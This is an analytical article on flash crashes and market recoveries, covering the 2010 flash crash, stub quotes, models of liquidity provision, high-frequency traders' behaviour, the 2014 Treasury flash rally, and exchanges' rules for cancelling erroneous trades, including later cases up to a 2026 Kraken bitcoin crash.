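Knight Capital's losses in August 2012 show the benefit of stopping. Faulty software at the firm, one of the largest American market makers, sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market, and no automatic limit shut it down. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, and outside investors had to rescue it within days. The cause was Knight's own software rather than a market crash, but the case shows how quickly a program that trades on a mistake can use up a firm's capital. A firm that paused for ten minutes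 in 2010 lost some revenue but could still buy afterwards.

### Stub quotes and the later ban

Registered market makers on the stock exchanges had to keep quoting, so many of those that withdrew left only stub quotes, which are token bids and offers far from the market price. When the real bids ran out, the exchanges' computers matched market orders to sell with stub bids, and some shares traded at one cent. Other shares were bought at stub offers of up to $100,000 each.

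According to CFTC and SEC staff, short sales (sales of shares the seller does not own) made up about 70% of trades against stub quotes between 2:45 and 2:50, and about 90% in the next five minutes. Nobody would choose to short a share at one cent, since it can hardly fall further, so these sellers had presumably sent market orders and got whatever price was left.

The SEC approved a ban on stub quotes in November 2010, and it took effect the next month. For large companies' shares and many ETFs, market makers had to quote within 8% of the best price in the market during most of the day, and within 20% near the open and close. For other listed shares the limit was 30%. Under the 8% limit, if the best bid was $50, a market maker could bid no lower than $46.

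The ban makes a trade at one cent much less likely, but it does not keep much liquidity in the market. The duty covers as few as 100 shares, so a large sale can use up the required bids almost at once. The limit also moves with the market, so no firm has to support the price during a crash. If the best bid falls to $40, a market maker may bid $36.80.

### The price of selling immediately

*Liquidity and Market Structure* (Grossman and Miller, 1988) gives a simple model of why prices fall when market makers leave and rise when they return. In the model, someone wants to sell shares now, but the investors who will want to own them have not yet arrived. Market makers buy the shares and hold them in the meantime. The price might fall while they wait, so they buy only at a discount to the price they expect later. The seller pays this discount for immediacy, the ability to trade without waiting.

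The size of the discount follows from three steps:

1. Each market maker buys more shares when the discount is larger and fewer when the risk is greater. The number it buys equals the discount divided by (risk aversion × price variance). Price variance measures how widely the later price might vary, and risk aversion measures how much extra profit a trader demands for bearing that risk.
2. The seller faces the same choice. Selling everything at a discount is expensive, so the seller keeps some shares. If everyone is equally averse to risk, the seller keeps as many as each market maker buys.
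3. The shares are therefore divided equally among the market makers and the seller, which makes one more party than the number of market makers. Their holdings must add up to the quantity the seller started with.

Rearranging gives the formula:

discount = (risk aversion × price variance × quantity to be sold) ÷ (1 + number of market makers)

If the number of market makers falls from nine to one, the bottom of the fraction falls from ten to two, so the discount becomes five times as large. Withdrawal often comes with greater uncertainty. If the typical size of price moves doubles, the variance becomes four times as large, because it depends on the square of the move. The table starts from a discount of ten cents a share and keeps the quantity and risk aversion the same.

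| Situation | Market makers | Price variance | Discount per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary afternoon | 9 | Normal | $0.10 |
| Eight market makers leave | 1 | Normal | $0.50 |
| They leave and price moves double in size | 1 | 4 × normal | $2.00 |
| They return but price moves stay large | 9 | 4 × normal | $0.40 |
| Price moves return to normal as well | 9 | Normal | $0.10 |

The last two rows help explain why traders' checks matter as well as their return. Most of the discount disappears when eight firms come back, but the rest disappears only when traders become less uncertain about the price, for example by learning that their data were sound and no disaster has occurred.

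The model assumes that later buyers always arrive and that sellers know nothing bad about the company. The rebound follows from these assumptions, so the model does not prove that a real fall will reverse. If sellers did have bad news, market makers would expect a lower price later and would return with lower bids.

The buyers also don't have to be the firms that left. In the model, a market maker is anyone willing to hold the shares for a while. In the E-Mini data from Kirilenko and colleagues, high-frequency traders and ordinary market makers were net sellers during the recovery. The fast firms may have helped by quoting prices again, but buying by slower investors lifted the futures market.

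### Many smaller falls

One crash is not enough evidence to tell whether recoveries of this kind are normal. Christensen, Oomen and Renò (2020), in *The drift burst hypothesis*, looked for many similar moves by testing whether a price was trending unusually fast for its recent volatility. They call such a trend a drift burst. For example, if a price makes 100 moves of one cent, each equally likely to be up or down, it typically ends about ten cents from where it started. To end 60 cents lower, it would need 80 moves down and 20 up, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

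Christensen and colleagues found about one drift burst a week on average in data covering shares, bonds, currencies and commodities, and prices partly or fully reversed after most of them. The reversals were stronger after falls with heavy trading. That fits the Grossman and Miller model, in which someone selling a large amount in a hurry has to accept a large discount, which later disappears. If this explanation is right, the 2010 crash was an extreme case of a kind of price move that markets regularly recover from.

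Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Do designated market makers provide liquidity during downward extreme price movements?*, applied the same test to 37 large French shares in 2013 and found 148 sharp falls. A typical fall lasted nine and a half minutes, and the average drop was 1.35%. None triggered the Paris exchange's safeguards, so all ended without a trading pause, as did the 2014 rally in US Treasury prices.

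But most of the French falls did not fully reverse. Judging by the averages, prices regained about a quarter of what they had lost in the 121 falls that hit one share or only a few, and about a third in the 27 that were part of a much wider fall. Bellia and colleagues measured the recovery over a period three times as long as the fall, and using closing prices instead made no noticeable difference. So most of these were not flash events in the full sense. Traders came back, but often at a lower price, because the sellers had been at least partly right that the shares were worth less.

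### Whether fast traders absorb the selling or add to it

*High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) gives the most favourable account of fast traders. The paper examines 40 large shares traded on Nasdaq in 2008 and 2009, dividing each day into ten-second intervals and picking out the largest 0.1% of price moves, about 45,000. On average, high-frequency traders absorbed the pressure by buying when others were selling heavily and selling when others were buying. It found little evidence that these traders caused the moves.

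This held only when one share moved alone. When several moved sharply at once, the high-frequency traders took more liquidity than they supplied. Diversification is one likely reason. Suppose a firm holds $1 million in each of 20 shares, and each holding typically gains or loses $20,000. If the shares move independently, gains and losses partly cancel out, and the firm typically gains or loses about $89,000 overall. If they all fall by that typical amount together, the firm loses $400,000. A fall in many shares also looks more like a response to real news, as it did to the traders who feared a catastrophe in 2010.

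Bellia and colleagues found the same divide among high-frequency traders that had formally agreed to make markets in Paris. When a single share fell, these designated market makers bought, and those belonging to investment banks did so at every stage of the fall. When many shares fell together, specialist high-frequency firms sold in the middle of the fall and the investment banks' market makers sold near its end, while slower traders bought throughout.

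Under the Paris agreement, these firms had little reason to behave otherwise. They had to quote both a bid and an offer 95% of the time, but needed the best price in any one share only 10% of the time. In return, they could earn up to about €20 on €1 million of trades where they had supplied the waiting order, instead of paying the usual fee of €55. An average fall in the sample would cost the holder of €1 million of shares about €13,500, far more than a firm could gain from the fee discount on trades of the same value.

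An earlier version of the study, *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes* (Bellia, Christensen and colleagues, 2020), was harsher, concluding that high-frequency traders "actually consume liquidity when it is most needed", while slow traders supply it. The later version separates isolated falls from widespread ones, which brings its results much closer to those of Brogaard and colleagues. But all 27 widespread French falls took place on two days, 17 April and 3 September, so the finding that designated market makers sell in widespread falls rests on very few independent events.

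Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) disagree with Brogaard and colleagues more directly. They studied price moves lasting a second and a half in 74 Nasdaq shares from 2008 to 2010. In the most extreme moves, high-frequency traders made the falls significantly worse, while slower traders helped support prices. For mini flash crashes, which they identified by a different rule, the evidence on fast traders was ambiguous.

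The studies disagree partly because they count different price moves. On 25 June 2013, shares in the French company Technip fell 2.35% in 15 minutes around noon. The largest ten-second drop of the day was 0.25% and came about an hour earlier, when the price was fluctuating with little overall change. A search for the largest ten-second moves would have picked the earlier drop and probably missed the 15-minute fall. Bellia and colleagues found that the two methods mostly identified different events. A firm might also sell in the first second of a fall and buy over the next ten, so it could add to the selling pressure in one study and absorb it in another.

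### Why the traders left and returned

Traders who leave because they have reached a loss limit or doubt their data may want to buy but be unable to. Others may leave because they expect to buy more cheaply in a few minutes. According to Sokolov's *Three Essays on Liquidity in Modern Markets* (2017), a firm can respond to falling prices by staying and building up a position in the hope of a rebound, or it can leave because it has limited capital and may be trading against someone better informed. Using American and Canadian data, Sokolov found that the incentive to stay was usually stronger.

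Brogaard, Sokolov and Zhang later studied how extreme price moves end. According to Quantpedia's summary of their work, *Market Makers and Extreme Price Movements*, liquidity providers first scaled back, then stepped in and profited from the reversal. A deliberate strategy explained the results better than a shortage of capital did.

If the same was true in 2010, the firms' accounts of their checks are incomplete. They may have delayed partly out of caution and partly to get a better price. Either motive would bring buyers back, but a firm waiting for a bargain has a reason to let the price fall further first, and some of what people lose by selling in the meantime becomes that firm's profit.

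### The false tweet of April 2013

Shortly after 1 pm on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow lost more than 140 points, about 1%, within roughly two minutes. The companies in the S&P 500 briefly lost about $136 billion in market value.

The report was easy to check. Journalists at the White House could see that there had been no explosion, other news organisations were not reporting one, and Associated Press staff quickly said that hackers had taken over the account. A White House spokesman confirmed that the president was unharmed. Within about five minutes of the tweet, share prices had recovered nearly all of their losses. The recovery did not depend on the market-wide circuit breaker, because the fall was far too small to trigger it.

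Here the whole fall depended on a single claim, and traders had no reason to keep selling once they knew it was false. In May 2010, with no such claim to disprove, traders had to rule out faulty data, a failure at an exchange and some unknown disaster, which helps explain why many shares took ten minutes or more to recover.

If the White House report had been true, the same checks would have confirmed it, and traders would have had good reason to stay away or sell more. The French falls on 17 April 2013 came on the day the government announced new austerity measures after cutting its growth forecast. Buyers who assumed every sudden fall was a mistake would have lost money on much of what they bought.

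Even buyers who are certain that prices are too low need capital to buy. When the Dow fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987, the New York Stock Exchange relied on specialists, firms with a duty to make markets in particular shares. Many bought heavily as prices fell, and some ran short of capital. The Dow took more than a year to recover that day's loss. The fall was much larger than in any of the recent flash events and had other causes besides a lack of market makers, but specialists who had used up their capital could not have bought much more even if they had thought shares were a bargain.

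## The 2014 Treasury rally, which reversed without a pause

On the morning of 15 October 2014, the price of the ten-year US government note rose sharply for six minutes and lost most of the gain in the next five. No news explained either move, and trading never stopped. The main account is a July 2015 joint report by staff of the U.S. Treasury, Federal Reserve Board, New York Fed, SEC and CFTC, who had the trading records and order books of the main electronic platforms.

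Traders of Treasuries (US government bonds) usually talk about yields instead of prices. A bond's interest payments are fixed, so its yield, the return a buyer earns, falls when its price rises. Suppose a ten-year note costs $100 and pays $2.02 a year, a yield of 2.02%. If buyers become willing to accept 1.86%, they will pay about $101.45 for it.

The ten-year yield fell from 2.02% at 9:33:19 to 1.86% at 9:39:39, then climbed back to 1.99% by 9:44:35. At those yields, a note priced at $100 would rise to $101.45 and then fall to $100.27. The yield typically varied by only about 8 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) over a whole day, so a move of 16 in just over six minutes was unusual, even though a 1.4% price rise would be unremarkable for a single share.

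### The morning before the rally

Yields had already been falling for an hour. At 8:30 the government reported that retail sales excluding cars had dropped by 0.2% in September, when economists had expected a rise of 0.2%. The ten-year yield fell 11 basis points in the next 25 minutes. The market's response to similar surprises over the previous two years suggested a fall of about two basis points.

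Some of the difference probably came from the many investors who had borrowed money to bet that interest rates would rise. As rates fell, they closed these positions, which pushed yields down further. This helps explain the strong reaction to the retail figures, but not the rally at 9:33, which began more than an hour after the figures came out. The agencies' staff found only modest changes in any group's net holdings during that rally.

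Yields kept rising after 9:45. The ten-year note ended the day at 2.14%, only 6 basis points below the previous close, after moving within a 37-basis-point range. Only three days since 1998 had had a wider range, and all three had major policy news, such as the Federal Reserve's expansion of its bond buying in March 2009. Someone who bought $100 million of notes at the peak price would have lost about $1.2 million within five minutes and about $2.5 million by the close.

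### No pause and no cancelled trades

The cash market, where dealers and trading firms exchange the notes themselves on electronic platforms, had no circuit breakers in 2014. CME's exchanges, where Treasury futures trade, did have safeguards against very rapid price moves. The joint report mentions no futures pause that day and found that trading was continuous in both markets during the rally and throughout the day. Even a five-second stop like the one in the E-Mini in 2010 would have broken that continuity.

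Stop Logic would have had little to interrupt anyway, because the rally triggered very few stop-loss orders in the futures market, and those traded close to their trigger prices. The cash platforms did not offer stop-loss orders.

None of the platforms the staff studied cancelled or adjusted any trades, so anyone who bought at the peak bore the loss. Unlike some share prices in 2010, Treasury prices did not jump from one level to another with no trades in between.

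The futures market did slow briefly at about 9:34, when a few firms that hardly traded that day cancelled a very large number of orders far from the current price and the exchange's computers fell behind. But the delays lasted milliseconds and came more than five minutes before the peak, so they do not seem to have acted as an accidental pause.

### Who traded on the way up and on the way back

Bank dealers and principal trading firms did most of the trading. Bank dealers trade with clients and make markets, partly by hand. Principal trading firms trade only their own money, almost entirely through computer programs, and the largest are high-frequency traders. The table shows each group's share of trading volume in the ten-year note and its futures contract, and of the depth at the three best bid and three best ask prices.

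| Market and group | Volume, price rising (9:33–9:39) | Volume, price falling back (9:39–9:45) | Depth, price rising | Depth, price falling back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes, principal trading firms | 73.5% | 62.3% | 80% | about 65% |
| Notes, bank dealers | 21.4% | 33.6% | under 15% | about 30% |
| Futures, principal trading firms | 68.4% | 56.6% | 64% | 52% |
| Futures, bank dealers | 14.1% | 24.5% | under 15% | about 30% |

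These are shares of a much smaller order book than usual. Between 9:30 and 9:45, depth in the ten-year note was about 20% of its average for that time of day, while volume during the rally was six to ten times its usual level. Principal trading firms cut the quantities they quoted but kept their bids and offers close together. Bank dealers widened the gap between theirs, and at times they offered few or no notes for sale, much as bids disappear in a crash.

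The dealers' larger share as the price fell back fits the view that returning market makers bring prices back to normal, but the dealers may have returned because the price had already turned. Besides posting new offers, they sold notes to other traders' waiting bids, mainly to reduce positions they already held, and this helped push the price down.

Some of the principal trading firms' programs supplied the offers that buyers took, while others did much of the buying that drove the price up. Across the whole group, the buying and selling nearly cancelled out. The agencies' staff found that most of the aggressive purchases increased a program's existing exposure, so they look more like bets that the price would keep rising than like market makers buying back what they had just sold.

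Some firms traded with themselves, perhaps because one of their programs bought from another. These self-trades made up 14.9% of volume in the ten-year note while prices were rising, compared with 5.6% on a set of ordinary days in April 2014. Volume therefore overstated how many investors wanted to own the notes.

Of the 37 principal trading firms active in the ten-year note that day, the top ten did 94% of the group's trading. If a few of them had switched off their programs, as several share-trading firms did in 2010, the market might not have stayed continuous.

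### How a thin order book kept working

A market with a fifth of its usual depth can keep trading if firms replace their orders quickly. Suppose the offers near the best price normally total $100 million, and firms cut them to $20 million. Someone who wants $100 million of notes at once will have to pay well above the best price. But if firms post another $20 million every second, a buyer can get the same amount in about five seconds by splitting it into small orders. Each new offer may be slightly more expensive, so the price rises steadily instead of jumping.

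In the 2014 records, individual trades were smaller than usual. An order for $100 million, large but not unusual in this market, would have had to trade at prices far from the best available.

*The Treasury Market Flash Event of February 25, 2021* (Aronovich, Dobrev and Meldrum, 2021) examines a later event, in which Treasury prices dropped sharply after a weak auction of seven-year notes, then recovered most of the drop within an hour. The paper found that the market absorbed orders well in the ten-year note but not in the 30-year bond. In the ten-year note, incoming orders were generally smaller than the quantity on display, and the spread stayed fairly stable. In the 30-year bond, incoming orders often used up the quantity on display at the best few prices, and the spread repeatedly widened until new orders arrived.

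In the E-Mini in 2010, new bids arrived far too slowly. CME Group reported that just before the pause, sales of 1,100 contracts pushed the price down 12.75 points in about half a second, and the spread briefly reached 26 ticks (a tick is the smallest possible price change). In ten-year Treasury futures, the spread averaged 1.2 ticks on 15 October 2014, compared with about 1.05 on calm days. A daily average can hide a brief widening, but principal trading firms also kept their spreads tight during the rally itself.

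Aronovich and colleagues found that, after the price had recovered, the order book for the ten-year note needed five business days to regain three-quarters of the depth it had lost. Until then, the market depended more than usual on fast firms continuing to replace their orders. Across ten episodes of stress in the Treasury market since 2008, depth generally took longer to return when investors were more uncertain about the economy. The recovery took 149 business days after Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008.

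### What turned the price at 9:39

A group of large sell orders in the futures market may have stopped the rally. Someone had placed them earlier at prices well above the market, mostly in the 30-year future. Traders there can see only the ten best prices on each side of the order book, so the orders became visible only when the price rose close to them, at around 9:39. The rally ended at about the same time. Most of the orders never traded, so if they did stop the rally, it was because other traders saw how much was for sale at slightly higher prices.

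As with the 2010 pause, the timing alone proves little, because orders waiting far above the market become visible only when the price reaches a new high. The agencies' staff did not treat the orders as an explanation and wrote that questions about what triggered the move and its reversal "remain open".

### Later research on the cause

In February 2016, JPMorgan analysts argued that the cash market had seized up first and disrupted the futures market, the reverse of what many traders believed. According to ThinkAdvisor's *JPMorgan has new theory about what really caused the flash rally* (2016), they found that volume in ten-year notes spiked shortly before the yield plunged, while futures volume peaked only after the yield had reached its low. Futures were also cheaper to trade that day.

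This is good evidence that the futures market held up better, but weaker evidence that the trouble began elsewhere, since volume can peak in one market while prices move first in another. The joint report's records show that when the largest trading firms traded in both markets, the futures trade usually came first and the cash trade followed about five milliseconds later.

Levine, Hale and Floridi (2017), in *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash*, looked for the cause in the stock market, which had opened at 9:30. They counted mini flash crashes, in which a share's price moves by more than 0.8% within a second and a half and then changes direction. They found 13 in the three minutes before the Treasury rally, while no three-minute period in the previous ten trading days had more than five. They suggested that trading programs detected the instability and moved money into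 Treasuries for safety.

The number of mini crashes is striking, but the theory that they caused the rally has problems. Twelve of the 13 happened before 9:31, more than two minutes before the rally, which is a long delay for programs that react in milliseconds. Share trading in those three minutes was also nearly twice as heavy as usual. Relative to the number of trades, mini crashes were only about 14% more frequent than at the same time on 8 October, when Treasuries made no comparable move. Levine and colleagues reply that the mini crashes may have caused some of the extra trading, and they accept that their data cannot prove cause and effect. The joint report also found little sign of unusual trading links between Treasuries and the E-Mini, which counts against the theory.

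*Fragilities in the U.S. Treasury Market* (Bouveret, Breuer and colleagues, 2015) puts more weight on the market's structure than on any trigger. Traditional dealers had become less willing to hold large inventories, and electronic firms had taken over much of the market making. This could explain why the market was vulnerable, but not why yields moved so sharply at 9:33 on October 15, 2014. Five years later, Liberty Street Economics' *A Look Back at the October 15, 2014, Flash Rally* (2019) still described yields as having moved "for no apparent reason."

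### What the rally implies about pauses

The rally is strong evidence that a flash event can end without a pause. Prices in one of the world's largest markets turned round within minutes, although no exchange stopped trading. Unlike most of the French share falls of 2013, this move reversed fully. The yield regained 13 of the 16 basis points it had lost in five minutes and the rest later in the day.

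The Treasury rally is much weaker evidence about whether the E-Mini needed its pause in 2010. Depth in the E-Mini had fallen to less than 1% of its level that morning, while Treasuries kept about a fifth of their usual depth. The two figures are not exactly comparable, since the E-Mini figure covers one second and the Treasury figure covers fifteen minutes, but the difference in spreads also suggests that Treasuries stayed more liquid. The Treasury order book never emptied, so it had less need of a pause to refill.

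The E-Mini market also had to absorb a much larger imbalance. When the E-Mini hit its low, the mutual fund still had about 40,000 contracts to sell. The Treasury records contain no exceptionally large order or chain of stop-loss orders behind the rally, so little remained to prevent a reversal once the aggressive buying stopped.

A pause at 9:36 could still have helped, because dealers might have returned with offers sooner and fewer people would have bought near the top. Bouveret and colleagues recommended better safeguards, as well as incentives for firms to supply liquidity. In December 2014, CME added price limits for interest-rate futures, partly to deter sharp moves when order books are thin. According to CME Group's notice, *SER 7259*, the limits are tighter outside regular hours, when fewer firms are trading. During regular hours, they are so wide that only the most extreme price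 moves would trigger a circuit breaker.

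## The view that cancelled trades limited the losses

On this view, the crash of 6 May 2010 did little harm partly because the stock exchanges cancelled thousands of the worst trades that evening, after the market had closed. Many people who had sold shares at the bottom got them back. If a stop-loss order had sold a $40 share for one cent, the seller returned the cent and kept the share. By contrast, purchases of Treasuries at the peak in October 2014 were not cancelled.

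Cancellation cannot explain why prices recovered, because most shares had recovered by about 3:00, an hour before the market closed and the exchanges decided which trades to cancel. It also played no part in the futures market. Duffy said in testimony printed in *Senate Hearing 111-774* that CME's exchanges had not cancelled or repriced any trades. Cancellation could still change who bore the losses in shares and ETFs, and the trading records show roughly how much it did.

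### How the exchanges settled on 60%

American exchanges already had rules for cancelling "clearly erroneous" trades. An exchange compared a trade with a reference price, usually the last price before it, and could cancel the trade if the gap reached a set percentage. For an event that affected five or more securities, the exchanges could set that percentage at 10% or higher.

Schapiro (2010), then chairman of the SEC, said in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* that as trading closed, officials from all the stock markets worked out a common standard for cancelling trades. They would cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 at a price at least 60% above or below the last price at or before 2:40. Nasdaq coordinated the process and announced the result the same day, as InvestmentNews' *No tech or system failures associated with yesterday's decline* reported.

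The 60% line seems to have been a compromise. *Investors Riled Over 60% Rule From Stock Markets Bizzare 20-Minute Crash* (Jer, 2010), a blog post that drew on Reuters, reports that a Nasdaq executive described it that way to Congress. The line was unusually high, since staff of the CFTC and SEC understood that exchanges typically chose 10% to 20% when an error affected one or a few securities. One advantage of the higher line was that hardly anyone could defend the trades beyond it as sensible judgements of what a company was worth.

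The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ OMX BX, Inc* (2010), the order that approved new cancellation rules that September, described the process as insufficiently clear and cited reports that it had added to investors' confusion. BATS, one of the exchanges, told the SEC that agreeing on the percentage had delayed the announcement.

### How much of the loss cancellation undid

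The exchanges cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities that day, about 88% of them from the 20 minutes that the 60% rule covered. Excluding off-exchange trades, the number of cancelled trades was about 160 times the daily average for the previous five weeks. ETFs made up 227 of the 326 securities, so more than a quarter of all ETFs had at least one cancelled trade. None of the 30 Dow companies had any, and only 12 companies in the S&P 500 did.

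At their 2:40 prices, the shares in the cancelled trades were worth $212.4 million. That is tiny beside the $56 billion of shares that changed hands between 2:40 and 3:00. But most of those trades took place close to normal prices, so a better comparison is with the other trades that went badly wrong. The CFTC and SEC staff counted ETF trades by how far below the 2:40 price they took place:

| Discount to the 2:40 price | ETF trades | ETF shares | Outcome under the 60% rule |
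|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 13,607 | 3.99 million | Stood |
| 20% to 30% | 3,714 | 1.14 million | Stood |
| 30% to 60% | 4,340 | 1.42 million | Stood |
| 60% to 90% | 2,038 | 0.72 million | Cancelled |
| More than 90% | 9,042 | 3.25 million | Cancelled |

The exchanges let stand nearly twice as many ETF sales at discounts of more than 10% as they cancelled. But sellers lost much more on the cancelled sales, receiving only about $7.7 million for nearly four million shares. If those shares were worth $38 each at 2:40, the average across all cancelled trades, their sellers lost about $143 million. Sellers in the first three rows lost between $46 million and $84 million. Cancellation therefore gave back roughly two-thirds of what ETF sellers lost at these large discounts, which is substantial support for the view.

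Cancellation did not help the far larger number of people who sold at smaller discounts. Investors sold $13.9 billion of ETF shares at prices less than 10% below the 2:40 level. An average discount of 1% on those sales would have cost the sellers about $140 million, as much as cancellation gave back to the sellers whose trades were cancelled. Some of that discount may have reflected real news, but much of it disappeared within minutes.

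Cancellation rescued short sellers as well as small investors with stop-loss orders. Short sales made up 42% of the cancelled trades. A trader who had shorted a $40 share at one cent would have had to buy it back at close to $40, so cancellation spared that trader a loss of nearly $40 a share.

More than a third of the cancelled trades took place at five cents or less, and the buyer was usually a market maker with a stub quote. Neither side had wanted such a trade. Cancelling it took a windfall from a firm that had not been trying to support the market, and probably would not discourage anyone from bidding in the next crash. But a buyer who paid $15 for a $40 share may well have meant to buy, and cancelling that trade could discourage similar bids.

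### How cancellation can drive buyers away

Suppose a share stood at $40 at 2:40 and was back at $40 by the close. The 60% cutoff for cancelling trades was $16. One investor sold 100 shares at $15, and the exchange cancelled the sale, so the investor again owned shares worth $4,000. Another sold 100 shares at $17. That sale stood, so the second investor was left with $1,700 and a loss of $2,300, despite having sold at a better price than the first.

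A buyer who paid $17 made $2,300, while one who paid $15 made nothing. According to Jer, investors who had lost money on stop-loss sales were furious about the rule, and buyers whose trades the exchanges had cancelled complained of being punished for supporting the market.

A buyer who had already resold could even lose money if an exchange cancelled the purchase but let the sale stand, a danger that trading firms had worried about during the crash. Someone who bought a share at $15 and resold it at $35 would then owe a share, and replacing it at $40 would turn a $20 gain into a $5 loss.

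If a buyer gains $20 when the purchase stands and loses $5 when it is cancelled, it comes out ahead on average unless the chance of cancellation is above 80%. But a market maker doesn't usually wait for a $20 gain. It might buy at $15.50 and resell a second later at $16.50, earning $1 if both trades stand. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the firm must pay $40 to replace a share it sold for $16.50, and it loses $23.50. The trade loses money on average once the chance of that cancellation is just over 4%. The risk is therefore greatest for firms that buy and resell quickly, while an investor who simply holds the share risks only a missed profit.

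During the crash, nobody knew below what price the exchanges would cancel trades. Under the rules as written, the cutoff could have been $36 (10% below the 2:40 price) or any lower price the exchanges chose. The exchanges let trades at $30 stand, but a firm bidding that price at 2:47 could not have known they would.

Cancellations could also hurt traders who had hedged. An arbitrageur might buy a cheap ETF and sell E-Mini futures against it to limit the harm from a further fall in the market. CME cancelled no trades, so if the ETF purchase was cancelled, the futures sale still stood. An arbitrageur who had sold one E-Mini contract at 1,060 would have been down $1,850 when the price reached 1,097, with no ETF shares to offset the loss. Commenters warned the SEC about this risk, and one added that firms unsure of their positions might trade less when liquidity was scarce.

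WatersTechnology's *Sharing the Flash Crash Pain* makes the same complaint more bluntly, saying that firms that pick up bargains and so help halt a fall face a good chance of having those trades cancelled in the following days. Such complaints show that the fear existed but not how many bids it removed, and in many shares enough buyers turned up anyway.

### Making the outcome easier to predict

In September 2010, the SEC approved rules, at first as a trial, that took away much of the exchanges' freedom to choose how far a price had to be from the reference price before they cancelled a trade. In an event that affected 20 or more securities, they would cancel trades at least 30% from the reference price. For five to 19 securities, the threshold was 10%. Exchanges would normally have to act within about 30 minutes of detecting a problem.

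Under the 30% rule, the cutoff for the $40 share is $28. The exchange would cancel both the $15 and the $17 sales, while a firm that bid $29 could expect to keep its purchase. The rule would have cancelled another 4,340 ETF sales on 6 May.

Separate cancellation thresholds applied to shares covered by the new single-stock circuit breakers, which paused trading after a price move of 10% within five minutes. A few trades could still take place before every exchange had stopped. If the $40 share triggered a pause at $36, the exchanges would cancel any of those late trades priced at least 5% below $36, which means at $34.20 or less.

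Exchanges still had discretion over the reference price and the period under review in the largest events, and two commenters doubted that the result would be much less arbitrary. Another commenter thought the rule could be manipulated, because someone who wanted trades to stand could cause an erroneous trade in one more security and so move the whole event from the 10% threshold to the 30% threshold.

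Four of the nine commenters wanted exchanges to correct the price of a bad trade instead of cancelling it. If an exchange had raised the $15 purchase price to $36, the buyer who resold at $35 would have lost $1 but would not have owed anyone a share. Correcting the price avoids that debt, the worst surprise for a buyer, although a firm still has a reason to hesitate before bidding $15 if it may have to pay $36.

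Others preferred to prevent bad trades. Larry Leibowitz of the New York Stock Exchange told the U.S. Senate that the need to cancel trades was a sign that a market was working badly, and that electronic exchanges had cancelled hundreds of thousands of trades since 2008. His own exchange had cancelled none on 6 May, probably because it slowed trading in shares that were moving sharply. He had a commercial reason to point this out, since the exchange's fully electronic rivals had cancelled thousands. From 2013, American exchanges phased in price bands that block trades too far from a share's recent average price. Rules that generally prevent exchanges from cancelling trades made inside the bands became permanent in 2022, so a firm that buys within the bands can be fairly confident that its purchase will stand.

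Nasdaq's representative at the hearing raised the issue of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will cover the loss. An investor who expects a bad trade to be cancelled has less reason to set a price limit on a sell order, and a broker has less reason to check for typing errors. The fixed percentages did not remove that problem, since any trade at a bad enough price would still be cancelled.

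### Three later decisions

On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million and instead created one worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of the order, but its algorithm sold about $1.4 billion of European shares before the trader stopped it. Sweden's main share index briefly fell by about 8%, then recovered most of the loss. Nasdaq Stockholm let the trades stand, so buyers kept their gains and other investors who sold in those minutes had to accept the prices they got. Citigroup lost about $48 million on the trades, and in 2024 British regulators fined it about £62 million.

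The New York Stock Exchange made the opposite choice on 3 June 2024. A fault in the industry's shared price-band system, one of the safeguards against erroneous trades, let Berkshire Hathaway's A shares trade at $185.10, more than 99.9% below the previous trading day's close of $627,400. The exchange halted trading and later cancelled every trade made during the fault at or below $603,718.30, less than 4% under that close.

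In the same episode, customers of Interactive Brokers, an online broker, sent in market orders to buy while trading was halted, presumably hoping to pay about $185. When trading resumed, those orders helped push the price as high as $741,971. The exchange declined to cancel these trades, and the broker took over many of its customers' positions at a cost of about $48 million. A bargain that an exchange will almost certainly cancel attracts buyers but does not help the market find a price.

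Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange, let even more extreme trades stand. On 21 November 2026, bitcoin fell to C$24,250 on its Canadian-dollar market. *Bitcoin Crashes to $17K on Kraken as Exchange Refuses to Reverse Trades* (Cole, 2026) puts this at about US$16,900, nearly 71% below the price elsewhere. Heavy selling had begun 12 hours earlier, and other cryptocurrencies also traded at odd prices against the Canadian dollar. In a statement that day, Kraken said its platform had processed orders correctly and it had found no sign of a security breach. It has not confirmed a cause.

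The low prices came from real trades, not a display error. Cole reports that in the 15 minutes from 08:00 UTC, 122 trades totalling about 10.69 bitcoin took place at prices below the equivalent of US$20,000 per bitcoin. Bitcoin was trading at roughly $58,000 elsewhere, so the sellers received at least $400,000 less than they could have got on another market. All 122 trades would have passed the threshold that the American stock exchanges set for cancelling trades in 2010.

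The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades less than 4% below the previous close, while Kraken kept trades at a discount of about 70%, so the size of the discount did not decide these cases. The cause of the bad price and the rules already in force seem to have mattered more. In New York, a system that all the exchanges shared had failed, and published rules gave a percentage to apply. Nasdaq Stockholm and Kraken said their systems had worked, which made it harder to justify taking profits away from people who had bought at the best price available.

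### Settlement and the time available to undo a trade

An exchange can cancel a share trade fairly easily because the trade is at first only a promise to exchange shares for money at settlement. In 2010 settlement came three business days after the trade, so shares sold on Thursday 6 May were due the following Tuesday. Nobody had delivered anything when the exchanges decided on Thursday to cancel trades, so the clearing house could drop those trades from its records and recalculate what each firm owed.

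The United States cut the delay to two business days in 2017 and to one on 28 May 2024. The European Union, Britain and Switzerland plan to move to one day in October 2027. A shorter delay leaves less time for the other side of a trade to go bankrupt before paying.

One-day settlement still leaves time to cancel trades on the same evening, and the New York Stock Exchange cancelled the Berkshire trades six days after it took effect. But it leaves less time to deal with the consequences. The buyer who resold at $35 owes a share, and a replacement bought the next morning would arrive one business day late under either timetable, so the buyer has to borrow a share to deliver on time. In 2010 that buyer would have had until Tuesday to find one, but today would have only until Friday. Appeals, and errors that nobody notices until the next day, also become harder to handle.

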